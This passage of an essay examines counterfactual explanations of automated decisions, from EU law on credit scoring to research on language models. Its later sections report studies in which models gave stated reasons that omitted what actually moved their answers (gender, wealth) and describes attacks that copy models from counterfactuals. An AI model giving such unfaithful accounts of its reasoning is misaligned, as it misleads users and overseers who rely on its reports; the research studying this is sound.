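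In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment about the woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union took the opposite view. It held that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result. The main purpose of this right is to let people use their other GDPR rights to express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judgment therefore supports two of Wachter and colleagues' aims, but it does not require a company to advise people on how to get a better result next time.

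The case shows why the explanation has to be accurate. Dun & Bradstreet, the company that assessed the woman's credit, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although its assessment had led to the refusal. The European court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison. The European court held that a bare formula would not be sufficient, and that even a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough.

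The court said only that the Vienna court *could* find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far different data would have led to a different result. This permits a counterfactual explanation but doesn't require one, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention it. The court also didn't say that the changes must be small or that the person must be able to make them, so a statement about the 65-year-old's age would qualify as well as one about his debt.

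A single counterfactual is probably not enough to explain a decision, because lenders that apply different principles can truthfully give the same one. A short list showing the effect of changing each feature would come much closer to an explanation.

German courts have since had to apply these principles to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) describes four cases before Germany's top civil court about how much SCHUFA must disclose about the origin of its scores. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the court decided in October that SCHUFA can't rely on a blanket claim of trade secrecy, and sent the cases back to a court in Dresden. The court also decided that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, which is closer to giving reasons than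 to giving advice.

The European Union's other right to explanation is Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this covers decisions in which a human takes part, unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. The wording resembles the American duty to give principal reasons. A lender that told the 65-year-old only about his debt would probably have left out a main element.

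It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and the European Union did not change Article 86 when it amended the Act that year. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For systems used in lending, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027.

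A Bulgarian court has already asked, among other questions, what Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a consumer to know from a service provider (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found a second case that relies on Article 86 and argued in May that neither could succeed on that basis yet. Even after December 2027, the amended Act will cover a private lender's existing model only if the model's design changes significantly. An applicant refused credit under an older model may have to rely on the GDPR.

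## Do black-box counterfactuals reveal a model's reasoning?

The lender could run its loan model as either of two programs. One calculates the score, income + 4 × years − 2 × debt, and approves anyone who reaches 40. The other never calculates a score. It works out the income an applicant needs,

required income = 40 − 4 × (years in job) + 2 × debt

and approves anyone who earns at least that much. For the original applicant, with an income of 40, 2 years in her job and a debt of 10, the score program gets 28 and compares it with 40. The required-income program gets 52 and compares her income with that. Both refuse her, and they agree about every other possible applicant too, because each condition is a rearrangement of the other.

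If two programs give the same verdict on every input, any counterfactual valid for one is valid for the other, so no number of counterfactuals can show which program the lender runs. An income of 52 would have been enough under both, though only the required-income program computes the number 52.

### Same outputs, different insides

Neural networks can also produce the same outputs from different internal values. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied simple networks that multiply the input by one table of weights to get a list of hidden values, then multiply those by another table to get the output. If the first table is changed to transform the hidden values reversibly, and the second is changed to undo that transformation, the output stays the same. For a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy, the researchers chose weights that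 made the items' hidden values form the shape of an elephant when plotted, without changing the network's answers for those items. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that in nonlinear networks, the kind used in practice, a given function allows an even wider range of representations.

Someone who knows a network's architecture can sometimes work out its weights from its inputs and outputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses a result by Phuong and Lampert about networks of ReLU units, which output 0 whenever their total input is negative. If the architecture is known, no layer is wider than the one before and some further conditions hold, the network's function determines its weights, apart from the order and scale of the units. When these conditions don't hold, different weights may produce the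 same function. In the paper's example, a network has one input, x, and two hidden units. When x is positive, the units can contribute x and 2x, or 1.5x each, and the output is 3x in both cases. An applicant usually knows neither the architecture nor the exact outputs, so this result doesn't help her.

The same-function argument proves that nothing about a model's internal steps follows from its counterfactuals alone, but it doesn't affect conclusions about which inputs matter. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, call a property testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must both have the property or both lack it. They prove that sensitivity to a feature is testable, meaning that changing the feature alone can change some verdict. An auditor can therefore use inputs and outputs to find out whether a lender's model responds to postcodes, or whether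 a cancer model responds to pen marks on X-rays, but not whether the lender's program calculates a score.

### Recovering the loan rule

Counterfactuals can reveal a great deal about the decision boundary to someone who knows what kind of boundary to expect. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, but doesn't know the numbers. The lender approves her if

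a × income + b × years + c × debt ≥ t

It also gives her the smallest change to each feature that would have been enough: an income of 52, five years in the job, or a debt of 4. Each altered application lies exactly on the boundary, so its total is t. All three start from her own application, so each change must add the same amount to her total:

12a = 3b = −6c

If a is 1, then b is 4 and c is −2. The application with an income of 52 gives t = 52 + 8 − 20 = 40, so she has the lender's whole rule. The counterfactuals don't fix the scale of these four numbers, but doubling them all wouldn't change any decision.

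One counterfactual is enough if it is the nearest by Euclidean distance. Yadav and colleagues observe that the shortest line to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes are proportional to the weights. In the nearest approved application by this measure, given earlier, her income, years in the job and debt change by 0.57, 2.29 and −1.14, a ratio of 1 : 4 : −2 apart from rounding.

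If she can't assume the model is a weighted sum, she knows much less. Another lender might approve anyone with an income of at least 52, at least five years in the job, or a debt of at most 4. All three counterfactuals are true of this lender too, and each is still the smallest change to that feature that would get her approved. But this lender would refuse her with an income of 46 and a debt of 7, which the original model approves. It would also approve someone who earns 20, has five years in the job and owes 30, whose score on the original model is −20. If she knows nothing about the form of the rule, she learns only that the three changed applications would be approved and that a smaller change to any one of those features alone would not be enough.

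### Copying a model

People who want to copy a model can learn more about it by collecting more counterfactuals. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) describes attacks that build a copy from a model's predictions and explanations. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove that the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets the decision boundary at a right angle even when the boundary is smoothly curved. Each nearest counterfactual therefore reveals the plane tangent to the boundary at that point.

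If the approved region has no dents or holes and a smooth enough edge, these planes enclose it more tightly as counterfactuals are added. With n counterfactuals and d features, the expected share of inputs that the copy gets wrong shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d−1)). Halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals with three features and about a thousand times as many with 21. Dissanayake and Dutta also mention a harmless use for such copies, in which applicants could pool what they have learned to estimate their chances before applying. This matters because applying for credit can itself lower a credit score.

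An attacker can use counterfactuals to copy a decision tree or random forest so exactly that the copy gives the same decision on every input. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes a program that starts with the whole space of possible inputs and requests the nearest counterfactual to its midpoint. The features that changed, and their new values, show where the model's decision can switch, so the program divides the space there and repeats the process in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision, and the program stops dividing it. The attack requires far more access than a refused applicant gets, because the service must always find the nearest counterfactual and search any region the attacker chooses.

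When the original model is a forest, the copy is a single decision tree. It makes all the same decisions, but through one series of tests instead of by combining the results of many trees. So even a perfect reconstruction of the decision boundary doesn't reveal how the original model reaches its decisions.

### Woodward's requirement of a general rule

A letter with one counterfactual gives the applicant far less than a copy of the model. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, argue that it gives too little to be a satisfactory explanation. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward, who thinks an explanation should answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On his account, an explanation of why a variable Y has the value y contains a generalization about how Y changes with another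 variable, X, and a statement that X has the value x. It must meet three conditions:

- Both parts are at least approximately true.
- According to the generalization, Y would be y if someone intervened to set X to x.
- Some intervention on X would give Y a different value, and the generalization gets that value right.

These conditions rule out a standard example of a bad explanation, that a man avoided pregnancy because he takes birth control pills and no man who takes them becomes pregnant. The generalization is true, but taking away his pills would not change the outcome.

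The lender's formula, together with the three numbers on the applicant's form, meets all the conditions. A counterfactual alone contains no generalization. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* gives the example of a man who earns $32,000 and would have got a loan if he had earned $35,000. He can't tell from this whether the model ignores his salary until it reaches exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The paper adds that physicists would not accept a list of such cases in place of the governing equation.

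White and d'Avila Garcez's program, CLEAR, provides both counterfactuals and an equation. It changes each feature's value step by step until the model's decision flips. It then generates 50,000 cases, runs the model on them, and selects about 200 that lie between the original case and points just past the decision boundary. It fits an equation to these cases. The equation can include squared terms and interactions between features, and it must match the model's prediction for the original case. Finally, CLEAR uses the equation to predict the value at which each feature would flip the decision, and reports how far each prediction is from the value that actually flips it.

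In one example, a network gave a patient a 72% chance of having diabetes. Her glucose level was 0.24 on a standardized scale. Lowering it to −1.08 changed the network's prediction, but CLEAR's equation gave the threshold as −0.72, understating the necessary change by more than a quarter. Across five case studies, CLEAR's equations were still over 40% more faithful on average than those of LIME, which has no built-in check of their accuracy.

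Woodward's conditions are easier to meet than this argument suggests. "With your job and debt, we refuse incomes below 52 and approve incomes of 52 or more" is a true generalization about the loan model, and it correctly predicts the decision when the income changes. It meets all three conditions, though it adds only a few words to the usual counterfactual. White and d'Avila Garcez's objection is better understood as being about depth, since the formula can be used to answer many more questions than this sentence can. But an equation fitted to inputs and outputs reveals no more about the model's internal steps than the sentence does. CLEAR could not distinguish the score program from the required-income program either.

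### How much does one counterfactual rule out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, judge an explanation by how far it narrows down the models that might be in use. They start with a class of possible models and keep those that make the observed prediction about the case. From these, they keep only the models for which the explanation would also be true. The explanation is informative if the set of models is less complex after this last step than before it.

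Complexity here means the ability to fit random noise. Pick n cases at random, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model in the set that best matches the labels. The average match over all such trials is the set's Rademacher complexity,

R = average of [ the highest value, over all models f in the set, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where σᵢ is the coin toss for case xᵢ and f(xᵢ) is the model's score, which lies between −1 and 1. An "explanation" that only repeats the verdict is perfectly accurate but rules out nothing, so this definition rightly rejects it.

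Günther and colleagues prove that whether a counterfactual is informative depends on what else is known:

| What is known | Is the counterfactual informative? |
|---|---|
| The model is a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | No |
| The model is a tree of limited depth | Yes, given enough random cases |
| The score can't change faster than a fixed rate, and the counterfactual's score is given | Yes |
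| No nearer input flips the verdict | Yes, even for the large classes in the top row |

The negative result holds because such flexible models can change their output at one point without changing it anywhere else. A deep enough tree could approve an applicant with an income of 52 and refuse one with an income of 52.01. Learning that it approves 52 therefore does not reduce the class's ability to fit labels assigned by coin toss. But a tree with at most K levels has no more than 2^K leaves, where it outputs its decisions, and the counterfactual uses up one of them.

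If there is a known limit on how fast the score changes, a counterfactual also limits the scores of similar inputs. Suppose the lender says that an income of £60,000 would have scored 48, and that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than 1 point. Then every income from £52,000 to £68,000 must score at least 40. A different kind of guarantee, that no input nearer to the original application than the counterfactual flips the verdict, establishes that all those nearer inputs get the original verdict.

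Exact solvers, including the one Khouna and colleagues used, provide this guarantee, though the search can be intractable for large neural networks. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that practical programs never provide it. The guarantee also helps explain why model copying can succeed despite these theorems. Günther and colleagues hold that collecting more uninformative explanations doesn't make them informative, but the copies with proven accuracy rely on nearest counterfactuals and on knowledge of the type of model or the shape of its boundary.

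It is less clear that this is the right measure of explanation. Learning the model's verdict on a single application makes no difference to the measure, because random cases almost never include that exact application, but that verdict may be the one the applicant cares about. In the earlier example of the clerk's typing error, learning that the model approves (52, 2, 10) answers the applicant's question, however erratic the model is elsewhere. Conversely, "we approve everyone who earns over 500 and owes nothing" would be informative, because it gives the verdict for a whole group of people, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused her.

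Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to explain one decision. They reply that explanations are hard to judge in isolation, and that all practical methods test the model on other inputs, so the results should reveal something about how it behaves there. This is a good reason to want informative methods, but it doesn't show that a true statement about one decision must be informative to explain anything. Information in their sense does seem necessary for drawing conclusions about other cases, as auditors and applicants planning to reapply do. But their definition only classifies explanations as informative or not, without measuring how informative they are. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves, and a counterfactual that takes up one of them still counts as informative.

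### Where does the counterfactual stay valid?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want providers to supply the missing information. They imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank who learns that $14,000 would have got her a loan. She plans to save the difference over two years. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 wouldn't hurt her application, and that $14,000 will still be enough when she is 34. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people the same advice. A complicated model can violate all these assumptions, and she couldn't tell from the counterfactual.

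An explanation card lists the conditions under which a counterfactual holds. In the paper's example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit records, the card advises an applicant with no savings to save 100 marks. A larger sum would also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans don't matter, but a change of job might. Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved get the same refusal and advice. The researchers prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a range like this around either the altered application or the original one.

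This definition requires that the altered application still be approved after small changes in any direction. When features are continuous, the smallest sufficient change never qualifies, because there are refused applications right next to it. An income of 60 does qualify for our applicant. The lender could tell her that 60 would have been enough, and that she would still get the loan as long as her income was above 58, she had been in her job for at least a year and a half, and her debt was at most 12. With that card, she would have known that she could lose the loan by moving to a better-paid job. The researchers leave the question of whether cards like this prevent misunderstandings to future studies.

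A card can describe where a verdict holds without showing that past cases support it. For example, a model may approve a small pocket of applications surrounded by refusals, even though no past borrower fell inside the pocket. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that never crosses the decision boundary connects it to a training case the model correctly puts in the same class. For each test case, they looked for counterfactuals with no such path, searching only as far as the nearest correctly classified training case with the other verdict.

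Depending on the dataset and model, 29% to 81% of the test cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure was for records of criminal reoffending. Logistic regression compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so each verdict covers a single unbroken region, with no isolated pockets. The same is true of the loan model. Laugel and colleagues tried three search methods on cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Depending on the method and dataset, 63% to 100% of the counterfactuals found were justified.

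They argue that an explanation unconnected to any existing medical case would be useless to a doctor, or even dangerous. That is right if the doctor wants to learn about the disease. But even if the nearest input that flips the model's verdict lies in a small region that arose by accident, the verdict really does change there. Someone checking the model would want to know that, as they would with an adversarial example.

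### What the inside adds

One could accept all this and still hold that a decision needs no explanation beyond how the output depends on the input. The two loan programs support this view because they reach the same decision as each other on every applicant. No applicant could be wronged by one and not the other, and the same facts about her determine the decision under both. If she asks whether her debt mattered, it would be odd to reply that this depends on the order in which the lender does its arithmetic.

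This works best when someone knows the whole function. In practice, people see only a few of its outputs, and knowing how the model works can help them infer the rest. The applicant could work out the complete rule from three counterfactuals only because she knew that the lender added up weighted features. The model's internals also matter to anyone who alters it. Braun and colleagues show that networks with the same function can respond differently to random changes in their weights, and that networks built to withstand such changes are much more constrained in how they represent the task.

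An experimenter with access to a program's internals can change an internal value without changing the input. In the required-income program, she could replace the stored 52 with 40 just before the final comparison. The program would then approve the applicant, although nothing on the applicant's form had changed. The score program has no stored 52 to replace, so this experiment can distinguish the two programs, which no counterfactual about the applicant could do.

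Internal states can also explain mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that judges whether two shapes are the same. Suppose two different shapes put the rest of the network into the state it normally has when the shapes match. According to the paper, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the shapes as the same, and that this helps explain the wrong answer. A counterfactual about the input would show only that a different shape would have changed the answer.

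Such experiments are harder on a neural network than on the required-income program, because the network may not have a single neuron that stores "the shapes are the same". According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the experimenter often has to translate the network's hidden values into another form first, for example by rotating them. The intervention then replaces part of the network's computation instead of just changing a few neurons. An applicant can't do this from outside, so the lender or an auditor would have to do it for her.

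## Can counterfactuals explain what a language model says?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, a network trained to continue text. The applicant sends a letter that states her income, her two years in the job and her debt, and the model writes a reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

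### Small changes to a text

Changing one number on the loan form left the other two as they were, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. A complete paraphrase, on the other hand, may change nothing that matters. Researchers therefore use several measures of the distance between two texts. Edit distance measures how much of the text was inserted, deleted or replaced. Semantic distance compares lists of numbers that another network computes to represent what each text means.

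One edit can also change several things at once. If "two years in my job" becomes "twenty years", the applicant also seems older.

The output is also harder to handle, because a reply is not a single verdict. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) adds a classifier that scores the generated text. The method then looks for changes to the prompt (the model's input text) that alter the score. The score provides something like a "refused" or "approved" verdict, but the explanation now covers the classifier as well as the language model.

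### Replies that depend on chance

The same letter might get a refusal from the model today and an approval tomorrow, so if an edited letter gets an approval, the edit may not be the reason.

One solution is to hold the randomness fixed. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a method of drawing tokens called Gumbel-Max. The program gives each token a random number from a distribution called the Gumbel, and picks the token with the highest

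log(probability of the token) + (the token's random number)

The program then picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. It finds out what the model would have written after a change by reusing the same random numbers with the new probabilities. In the paper's illustration, a model writes that its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the random numbers are kept, the model writes that purple is the color of lavender. With new random numbers, it might thank the user for asking instead.

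Suppose the lender's model gives "refused" a probability of 0.6 and "approved" 0.4, and the random numbers drawn for the two words are 0.2 and 0.5. Adding each random number to the natural log of its word's probability gives totals of −0.31 and −0.42, so the model writes "refused". If a revised letter makes the two words equally likely, the totals become −0.49 and −0.19, and the model writes "approved". Some other random numbers would have led to a refusal both times. Over many draws, one in six of the original refusals would have become approvals.

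That figure depends on the method. As Chatzi and colleagues note, other ways of drawing tokens give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. In this example, they could turn anywhere from one in six to five in six of the refusals into approvals. The counterfactual is a fact about the lender's program if the lender used Gumbel-Max and saved its random numbers, and otherwise it is partly an assumption. When the numbers weren't saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers values that could have produced the text, but it still assumes the Gumbel-Max method.

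*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token the model originally wrote, even when the revised prompt changes what that token means. For example, if the revised prompt swaps the meanings of "option A" and "option B", the method favours the same letter rather than the same decision.

The alternative is to compare probabilities. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, collect 50 answers to the original question and 50 to an edited one, and use them to estimate

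effect = Σ P′(y) log(P′(y)/P(y))

where P(y) is the probability of answer y before the edit and P′(y) is its probability afterwards. The effect is 0 if the edit changes nothing. For the revised letter it is 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares whole replies in a similar way and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

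Comparing probabilities requires no assumption about how the program draws its tokens, so it suits an auditor. But it can't show whether the revised letter would have changed the reply the applicant received.

### Why this word rather than that one?

A contrastive question about text can be about just one word. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2, an early language model, the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Ordinary methods for finding the most influential input word usually pick the last one, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model produced "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", which fit equally well after "from".

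Yin and Neubig score each input word by its effect on the difference between the model's scores for the fact and the foil. In the simplest version, a program erases the word, measures how far the score for the fact falls, and subtracts how far the score for the foil falls. Suppose the scores are as follows (these numbers are invented).

| Word erased | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|
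| None | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| "from" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "dog" | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| "stop" | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Erasing "from" lowers the score for "barking" by 6, more than erasing any other word. But it also lowers the scores for the two foils by 6, so the contrastive score of "from" is 0. For "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" scores (9 − 5) − (7 − 6) = 3 and "stop" scores 0. For "barking" rather than "walking", "dog" scores 1 and "stop" scores (9 − 8) − (8 − 10) = 3. Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in GPT-2, where "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying" and "stop" favoured it over "walking". They also give gradient-based versions, which are faster because erasure needs a separate run for every word.

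The contrastive method was tested on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. For example, "Katherine" rules out "himself" in favor of "herself" in "Katherine can't help herself". Contrastive scores generally ranked such deciding words higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers.

Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with a contrastive one. When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, the students couldn't rely on their own sense of what was correct, and contrastive explanations raised their accuracy only from 48% to 52%, about what guessing would give.

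The text classifiers that Jacovi and colleagues studied had a few classes to serve as foils, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which applies next-word contrast to newer models' mistakes, has a procedure for choosing a foil. The researchers search the model's ten most likely tokens for the highest-ranked one that would have led to a more correct answer. If there is none, they search the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and if that fails they choose a token themselves. The foil is thus a better next token, which makes sense when the goal is to understand an error.

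However, explaining why a model wrote a particular word may not explain its decision. If the lender's model has already written "We regret to inform you that your application has been", it probably favours "refused" over "approved" because of the word "regret", which it wrote itself.

### Do a model's stated reasons match what moves its answer?

The lender could also ask its model why it refused the applicant. Suppose the model replies that she owes too much. If changing the debt in her letter barely changes the chance of a refusal, the stated reason is wrong. If changing something the model didn't mention has a large effect, the answer is incomplete.

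Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023. According to Matton and colleagues, Turpin's team took ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups and added weak evidence that could favour either person. Some models then cited this evidence to justify choices that depended on a stereotype.

In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits but never gender.

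The full method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question and edit them one at a time. The researchers measure how much each concept affects the answers and how often the explanations cite it, then calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
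|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

There were only 30 questions of each type and the margins of error are wide, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man helped at a bake sale, and the models were asked who was generally incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, which made the question no less ambiguous, both GPT models often chose one of the men. The mention of wealth had contributed to their refusals, perhaps because of safety training, but the models left this out of their explanations.

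Newer models' explanations contain useful information, though not a great deal. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other language models had to predict how the tested model would answer the second case, first knowing only its answer to the first and then with its explanation as well. The measure was

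(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would score one third. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

Much of this benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. If so, that knowledge accounts for a small part of the benefit.

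Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were reversed.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's answers without being exact. For example, knowing that a model uses age is helpful even without knowing the age at which its answer changes. A harder test is to ask the model for the smallest change to the input that would alter its answer, then run the changed input to see whether it does.

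Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to rewrite inputs from six datasets so that the model would change its answer to a specified one. On film reviews, 42% to 99% of the rewrites produced that answer, depending on the model. The range was 6% to 100% on income prediction, excluding a model that almost never produced a usable rewrite, and 0% to 13% on school maths problems. The successful rewrites also varied greatly in how much they changed. On the income task, one model changed about 5% of the text and another 69%.

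The results depended heavily on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation when it answered the rewritten question. For one Mistral model, validity on the maths problems rose from 0% without the earlier conversation to 86% with it. The model may have just repeated the number the researchers had asked for, so a fair test needs a fresh conversation.

Film reviews are also an easy case. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change most readers' verdicts, so a model can make this edit without knowing anything about itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in a model's size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in how often its edits changed its own answer. On reviews, the Llama models went from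 4% at 1 billion parameters to 89% at 70 billion. The larger models write better counterfactuals, but this may be because they are better at judging what would change anyone's answer.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made the test stricter by using descriptions with only two to four features, such as a person's age and education. Each of their three tasks had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could run a model on every input, map its decision boundary and find the nearest valid counterfactual exactly. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3.

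When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that was far too large. o3's counterfactuals were always valid, but on average they went further than necessary by 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance on the three tasks. When asked what would make it predict a house price above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house available in 46% of cases. Similarly, telling the loan applicant that she would have been approved with an income of a million and no debt would not show her the smallest change she needed.

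When asked for the *smallest* change, the models usually made too small a change. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models gave the exact nearest counterfactual only 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

### Why do they fail?

A model might give a bad counterfactual because it can't predict its own verdicts, because it can't search for small changes, or because it has misunderstood the request. The maths problems don't distinguish these causes well, since poor arithmetic alone can also produce a bad counterfactual. For example, a Llama model asked to change a problem so that its answer became 25 wrote one whose correct answer was 22.

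Mayne and colleagues checked whether an unstable decision boundary could explain the failures on their simpler tasks. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. They also asked each model which of four houses was most similar to a given one. The reasoning model o3 was always right and two others were right about 99% of the time, so an inability to measure distance can't explain these three models' failures. It may explain some failures by the other models, which scored 58% to 72%.

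There was some evidence that the models misunderstood the question. In 30 samples of the reasoning it wrote before answering, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own verdict, and it often wrote as if the question were about another model. But when the researchers told it to predict its own verdict on each candidate, validity rose only from 21% to 23%, and its predictions were often wrong. This suggests that misunderstanding was not the main problem, at least for this model.

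*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the researchers specify the change to the input, so there is no need to search for one. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", and asked whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The model was completely right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although its answer changed in about half. Because the model was told what the change would be, its errors were failures to predict its own behavior.

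The lender can use a program to submit altered letters and record the verdicts, as Mayne and colleagues did to find the true decision boundaries, so it doesn't need the model to predict its own verdicts. Like any evidence from inputs and outputs, the results would show what the verdict depends on but not the steps by which the model reaches it.

### Can training improve self-prediction?

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on examples of how removing hints had changed its answers. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 8.9% to 83.4%. A Llama model of the same size, trained in the same way to predict Qwen's answers, reached 58.1%. The gap suggests that the trained Qwen model used something about itself that the Llama model could not. But training had changed its weights, so strictly it was predicting the original Qwen model. The task was also narrow, and predicting the effect of hints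 doesn't show that a model could say what income would have been enough.

Models can describe their own decisions with some accuracy even without such training. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices as 100 invented characters would. Both could report, with moderate accuracy, how much weight they gave to each attribute of the options. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated this with the Qwen3 models. The reports of one model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.83 for faithfulness, although it hadn't been trained to report anything. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to make the right choices but scored below zero, so a model can learn to decide in a certain way without describing it accurately.

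*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent with their descriptions of themselves, such as "I would refuse x₁ but not x₂". Li and colleagues note that such training could also change a model's behavior to match its explanations. If the lender's model said an income of 52 would be enough, training could make it approve the next applicant who earned 52. The statement would still be false of the earlier model, which refused the first applicant.
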